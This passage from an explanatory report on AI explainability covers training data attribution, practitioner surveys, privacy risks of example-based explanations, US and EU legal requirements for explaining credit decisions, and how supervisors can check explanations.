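| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The shortcuts did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many of the tests. This agrees with Rosser and Lee's experiment on risky financial advice, where comparing internal states reduced harmful answers more than influence functions did. But the vector filter cannot measure whether the model had anything left to learn from an example. If the model would already have written the same response, training on that example changes little, even if the example strongly activates the concept.

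Developers also have to choose the concept in advance, so the method will not reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. They usually find the direction by comparing texts that express the concept with texts that don't, so the label may again fit one set of texts and not another.

A readable concept can still be the wrong explanation for why certain data matter. Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with work by Coalson and colleagues on a small model that produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at language in general. The document scores lumped toxic passages together with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers separated these and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor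 of 4 to 10.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), starts from interpretable units in a model, rather than from a concept, and traces them back to the training data that produced them. In the addition case, one would look for the documents that gave rise to the unit for 6 + 9. These might include arithmetic lessons, but the unit also responds to astronomical tables and journal references, so they could equally be pages of numbers that never mention addition.

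## What practice and the law ask of explanations

### Who sees explanations at work

Companies mostly produce explanations for their own engineers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Engineers used explanations to look for faults in a model before release, and few organisations showed them to the people affected by the model's decisions.

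The paper describes eight systems in detail. Six used feature importance, a form of feature attribution. One used counterfactuals, and one used small image changes designed to fool the model. The explanations went to engineers in five systems and to loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators in the other three.

Several obstacles kept organisations from using examples to explain decisions to customers. Influential training examples took too long to compute while a customer waited, plausible counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations could reveal private data. Feature importance also caused problems when it conflicted with what experts believed, often because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Such conflicts can help engineers find faults but are of little use to customers.

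In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that feature attribution was still the most common method. Twenty-four of them had used it in a recent project, with 16 different techniques between them. Eighteen people said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it works better than examples.

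Fifteen of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly, and the same number said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either not checked whether explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Only three gave compliance with regulations as a goal. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer.

Researchers also give example-based methods little attention. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences. About 18% concerned feature attribution and 2% training data attribution. Only 11% included a study with users, so practitioners have little evidence about which kind of explanation helps people.

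Finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) put other requirements ahead of ease of understanding. The 20 interviewees, who spoke to the researchers between April and November 2025, regarded a system that was inaccurate or broke the rules as a liability, however well they understood it. Speed and cost then determined whether a system was practical. Ease of understanding affected whether staff would adopt the system and could defend its outputs.

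Evite and colleagues also report that some firms are experimenting with language models that turn Shapley values into sentences for call-centre staff and compliance officers. Even if the Shapley values are correct, the language model may describe them wrongly.

### When two methods disagree

Companies that use several explanation methods often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

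The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, because LIME weights and Shapley values measure different things. They compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. One had seen two methods explain the same refused loan, with one counting a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the other counting it against.

Krishna and colleagues turn these comparisons into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. Suppose one method's top four features are, in order, debt, income, missed payments and recent inquiries, and another's are income, debt, missed payments and length of employment. Their feature agreement is 3/4, but their rank agreement is 1/4.

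In a second study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Two sets of Shapley values, for example, may differ only because they use different reference applicants. When the methods disagree about what the model would do, an engineer can often check by running the model. If one method gives a bankruptcy a positive effect on the score and the other a negative effect, she can remove the bankruptcy from the application and see which way the score moves. This shows the bankruptcy's effect on that application, but not necessarily on others.

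### Real cases and real people

Showing past cases creates a privacy problem, because each case may be somebody's record. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured this problem for explanations that list the most influential training cases. They trained simple models on about 2,000 cases at a time, asked for an explanation of the output for each training case, and checked whether the explanation listed that case.

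When a training case was entered into the model, the example-based explanation often returned that same case, because a training case tends to influence the model's output for itself. Someone who already knows a person's details could therefore enter them and see whether the same record comes back. If it does, that person was certainly in the training data. For a model trained on hospital records, this would show that the person had been a patient.

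Small groups were often more exposed. The table shows results for explanations that list five cases.

| Data | Group | Share of the data | Records that appeared in their own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Everyone | 100% | 63% |
| Hospital | Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Hospital | Asian Americans | 0.6% | 70% |
| Incomes | Everyone | 100% | 21% |
| Incomes | Asians and Pacific Islanders | 3% | 40% |
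| Incomes | Black people | 10% | 16% |
| Incomes | People aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

Most of the pattern arises because unusual cases have more influence on a model. The exceptions are groups whose outcomes were easy to predict. Almost nobody under 20 in the income data earned more than $50,000, so no single young person's record had much influence. The figure for children is based on about four records in each training set, and Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary. With larger datasets, the share of exposed records fell slowly, but the number of people exposed rose.

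Feature attributions can also leak information. Shokri and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations gave attackers statistical clues about who was in the training data, though inferences from these clues could be wrong. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reviews 57 studies of the conflict between privacy and explanation, and reports attacks on many types of explanation method, including some in commercial use. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks and concluded that no kind of explanation is unsafe in every case and that no defence always works.

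A lender therefore can't solve the problem just by switching to feature attributions. It can avoid the most direct exposure by showing the applicant a constructed counterfactual instead of a real customer's file. Removing names from real files may not be enough, since an unusual combination of income, job and age can identify someone.

Prototypes have the opposite problem, because they can leave small groups out. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people in a minority may learn little about how the model treats them from prototypes drawn mostly from the majority. Suppose 4% of a lender's applicants are self-employed. If the lender's prototypes reflect the data, about 4% of them will be self-employed too, so a set of ten may include none. Counterfactuals based on typical approved applicants can have a related problem if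 they repeatedly require people in a minority to become more like the majority.

The lender could pick some prototypes from each group. But a small group has few records to choose from, and its members may be easy to recognise. The people prototypes leave out are often the ones exposed by lists of influential cases, so fixing one problem can worsen the other.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

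The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its detailed rules, known as Regulation B, require US lenders to tell people the specific reasons for refusing them credit. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), the lender must give all the principal reasons, and these must accurately reflect the factors it considered. It does not have to describe how each factor affected the application. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

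This requires a model-based explanation. One method the commentary suggests is a simple feature attribution, in which the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The commentary also lets the lender compare the applicant with people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and debts of 15, while the average applicant who only just passes has an income of 35 and debts of 12. In the loan formula, our applicant's income contributes 3 and her debt −5.

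| Comparison | Average contribution of income | Her shortfall on income | Average contribution of debt | Her shortfall on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5 | 2 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| Applicants who only just pass | 3.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 |

The main reason for refusing her is income in the first comparison and debt in the second. The shortfalls in the first row equal the sizes of her Shapley values on the log-odds scale when the average applicant is the reference. Under the official commentary, the lender can therefore choose the reference, and an applicant who receives only a list of reasons won't know which comparison produced it.

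Showing her similar refused applicants would not meet the requirement, because she would have to guess what the reasons were. A counterfactual on its own could also fail, because it can omit a factor that weighed heavily against her, as Barocas and colleagues noted. The lender could still add a counterfactual to the list of reasons, which would serve one of the law's purposes, to help people improve their credit.

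The other purposes are to help people correct errors and to discourage discrimination. O'Shaughnessy reports that an officer at one lender thought the notices made developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the public which variables they used. Other analysts say consumers can rarely understand or act on the notices.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces Regulation B, and its view of AI has changed with the administration. During Trump's first term, it said the rule was flexible enough to accommodate AI. In May 2022, under Biden, it published Circular 2022-03, which states that lenders cannot excuse poor explanations by saying a model is too complicated to understand. The circular also warns that explanations based on "approximate models" may not be accurate enough. Such models would include surrogates like the ones LIME fits. Some analysts think many such methods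 can comply.

The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether the circular is still in effect before relying on it. Regulation B and its commentary require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, even if the circular has been withdrawn.

Other US laws require different explanations. Under a 2019 Illinois law, companies that use AI to assess video interviews must tell applicants beforehand how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it uses. This is a global explanation, and unlike a letter sent after a rejection, it can help applicants decide whether to take part.

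### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this requires (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

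The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The last point resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, though a single counterfactual might not satisfy it. Our lender could write to the applicant that it uses only income and debt, and that it would have approved her at her current income with debts of $11,000 but not $12,000, or at her current debts with an income of $53,000. She would then know which features count and how large a change in either one would have altered the decision.

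This approach also works for models whose formula nobody could read, because the lender can check each statement by running the model. It becomes harder when many features interact, because the effect of changing one depends on the others. The lender would have to choose which changes to report, and might leave out the one most useful to the applicant.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court, a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see, so it may examine a formula that the applicant never receives.

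Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives a person harmed by a significant decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when the decision is not fully automated, such as when a loan officer decides after seeing a score. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, describes the right as covering high-risk uses in seven areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. It leaves out only one high-risk area, critical infrastructure.

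Experts disagree about whether the Act requires companies to use technical explanation methods. Shortly before the Act was published, Pavlidis (2024) noted in *Unlocking the Black Box* that the exact techniques were still undecided. To explain the system's role, a lender might only need to say that the officer saw a score and normally followed it. The "main elements of the decision" are closer to the principal reasons in a US notice. Similar past cases could illustrate either part of the explanation but probably could not replace it.

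The start date of Article 86 is less certain than it was. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers can argue about whether it was postponed too. An applicant should not rely on it before December 2027, though she can already use the GDPR right if her case qualifies.

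### A summary of the training data

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement began to apply to new models in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text.

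Such a summary describes the origin of a model's behaviour only in general terms. A newspaper might learn that the developer collected text from its website, but it would need training data attribution to learn whether its articles shaped a particular answer. It also could not search for a copied passage, as users of OLMoTrace can, because the developer does not have to publish the text.

The summary could still help people judge a model's capability. If it lists hardly any Welsh text, a Welsh speaker has a reason to test the model before relying on it. She would still need the test because a model may do better or worse in a language than the amount of training text suggests.

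### What a supervisor needs

Krutský and colleagues suggest that people affected by a decision and auditors both need faithful explanations, but otherwise have different priorities. Those affected need an explanation that they can understand without expertise and that suggests what to change, while auditors need one that an expert can check against the rules and existing knowledge.

Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends both local and global explanations. It puts local explanations first because the person affected needs to understand their own result. But an organisation often can't explain one result properly without understanding how the whole model behaves, and it also needs that understanding to check for unfairness and safety problems.

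For models that people can't read, the ICO suggests combining charts of how the model behaves, measures of which features matter, and counterfactuals. Before using counterfactuals, an organisation should check that the model's inputs include things people can change. It should also tell staff and the people affected that these tools give an incomplete picture.

The ICO notes that some banks and insurers use a readable model for customers but train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data to help choose or combine the readable model's features. It wants organisations to document this practice and hold the challenger to the same standards of explanation if it influences decisions. Otherwise, an applicant could receive an accurate formula containing a feature that nobody at the bank can justify.

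US banking guidance has taken a flexible approach. O'Shaughnessy describes SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 to help banks manage the risks of faulty or misused models. It recommended that independent staff with real influence challenge a model throughout its development and use. It also advised banks to use several tests, since a single test is rarely conclusive.

Explanation methods suit this approach better than they suit a pass-or-fail rule. A large Shapley value for an applicant's postcode gives a reviewer a reason to investigate discrimination, though it does not prove it. Unlike an applicant who has only the Shapley value, the reviewer can change the postcode on a sample of applications, compare error rates between areas, and ask the developers why they included postcodes.

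Supervisors can also learn from collecting many local explanations. Popoola and Sheppard describe work by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, who compared how much people in different groups would have to change to get a better outcome from models of credit and reoffending. Some groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts.

In the loan model, cutting debt by $4,000 raises an applicant's log-odds by one point. If refused renters score −2 on average and refused homeowners −1, renters would need to cut their debts by about $8,000 to reach the pass mark, and homeowners by about $4,000. This would not prove that the lender treats renters unfairly, since differences in income might account for the gap, but the supervisor would know where to investigate.

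Counting decisions can miss unfairness that explanations reveal. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both are approved, so approval rates would look equal, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. By comparing feature attributions for such pairs, the supervisor can find the difference before it changes the decision for someone closer to the pass mark.

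### Explanations that flatter the model

A firm that chooses its own explanations can choose ones that make its model look good. It might show only cases the model got right, or report whichever attribution method gives the least embarrassing reason. Even if each explanation is accurate, the overall impression can be false. Popoola and Sheppard cite research showing that developers can also build models so that LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. They argue that explanations added afterwards can never by themselves certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

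Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, tested how easily a developer could satisfy a rule with a poor explanation. Each week for seven weeks, a sociology student drafted a policy and a computer science student tried to comply with it, often by looking for a poor explanation that still met the wording.

The requirements in the first drafts were easy to meet. One draft required a plain-language statement of a medical tool's "general functional nature", and the engineering team did not know what to add beyond saying that the tool used AI and naming the model. Another required the tool to display its confidence, but did not specify whether this meant the model's probability, its accuracy or something else.

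By the seventh week, the draft specified who each explanation was for and what it should help them do. Developers had to explain individual outputs, describe the tool's most dangerous or common limitations, and give at least one concrete example each of good use and misuse. The draft therefore combined model-based and example-based explanations, using examples mainly to show what the tool could and could not do.

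The draft still did not require evidence that the explanations worked. The team came to see user studies as important evidence, because a developer can meet every requirement about content and still leave readers confused. The test was limited to two students working with public datasets, and a company's lawyers would probably find more loopholes than one student did.

A supervisor can make selective explanation harder by choosing the cases herself, including some the model got wrong. She can also require the firm to commit to its method and reference group before it sees the results. For a hidden model, access to the model matters more than the wording of the explanation, because access lets her run the model on altered inputs and check whether the firm's statements are true.

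### The dispute over explanations added afterwards

Some critics want regulators to stop accepting such explanations for important decisions. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, complain that most policies call for "explainability" without specifying whether the model itself must be readable or an explanation added afterwards is enough. They want policymakers to decide which of the two each context requires. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the policy with a surrogate that only approximates its model, much as Rudin warned.

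Witzel and colleagues run PolyML, a company that develops AI models, and their paper presents a new technique for building explainable models. They would benefit if regulators adopted their advice, which is a reason to check their argument but does not refute it. Their argument covers traditional machine learning but not generative AI.

That limit matters because no readable version of a language model exists to replace it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but accept that explanations added afterwards are often the only ones available for many modern systems. Banning such explanations would leave users of a language model with less information without making the model easier to read.

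The critics have a stronger case in lending, because a lender can usually build a readable model and the applicant is entitled to accurate reasons. The ICO's preference for readable models on social and demographic data also supports their case. A lender that chooses an opaque model should have to show that the model predicts repayment better than a readable one, and that the reasons in its letters match what the model does.

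The Bank for International Settlements took a more permissive view in its 2025 paper on explainability in finance, *Managing explanations*. It acknowledges that current explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that banks may struggle to meet existing rules on model risk with models they can't explain. But it suggests that regulators could allow such models where they perform better, if banks have adequate safeguards. For the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict opaque ones to certain types of risk, or set a minimum for the calculated capital. A minimum protects depositors by limiting the damage from a faulty model even if nobody can explain it, but it doesn't give refused applicants any reasons.
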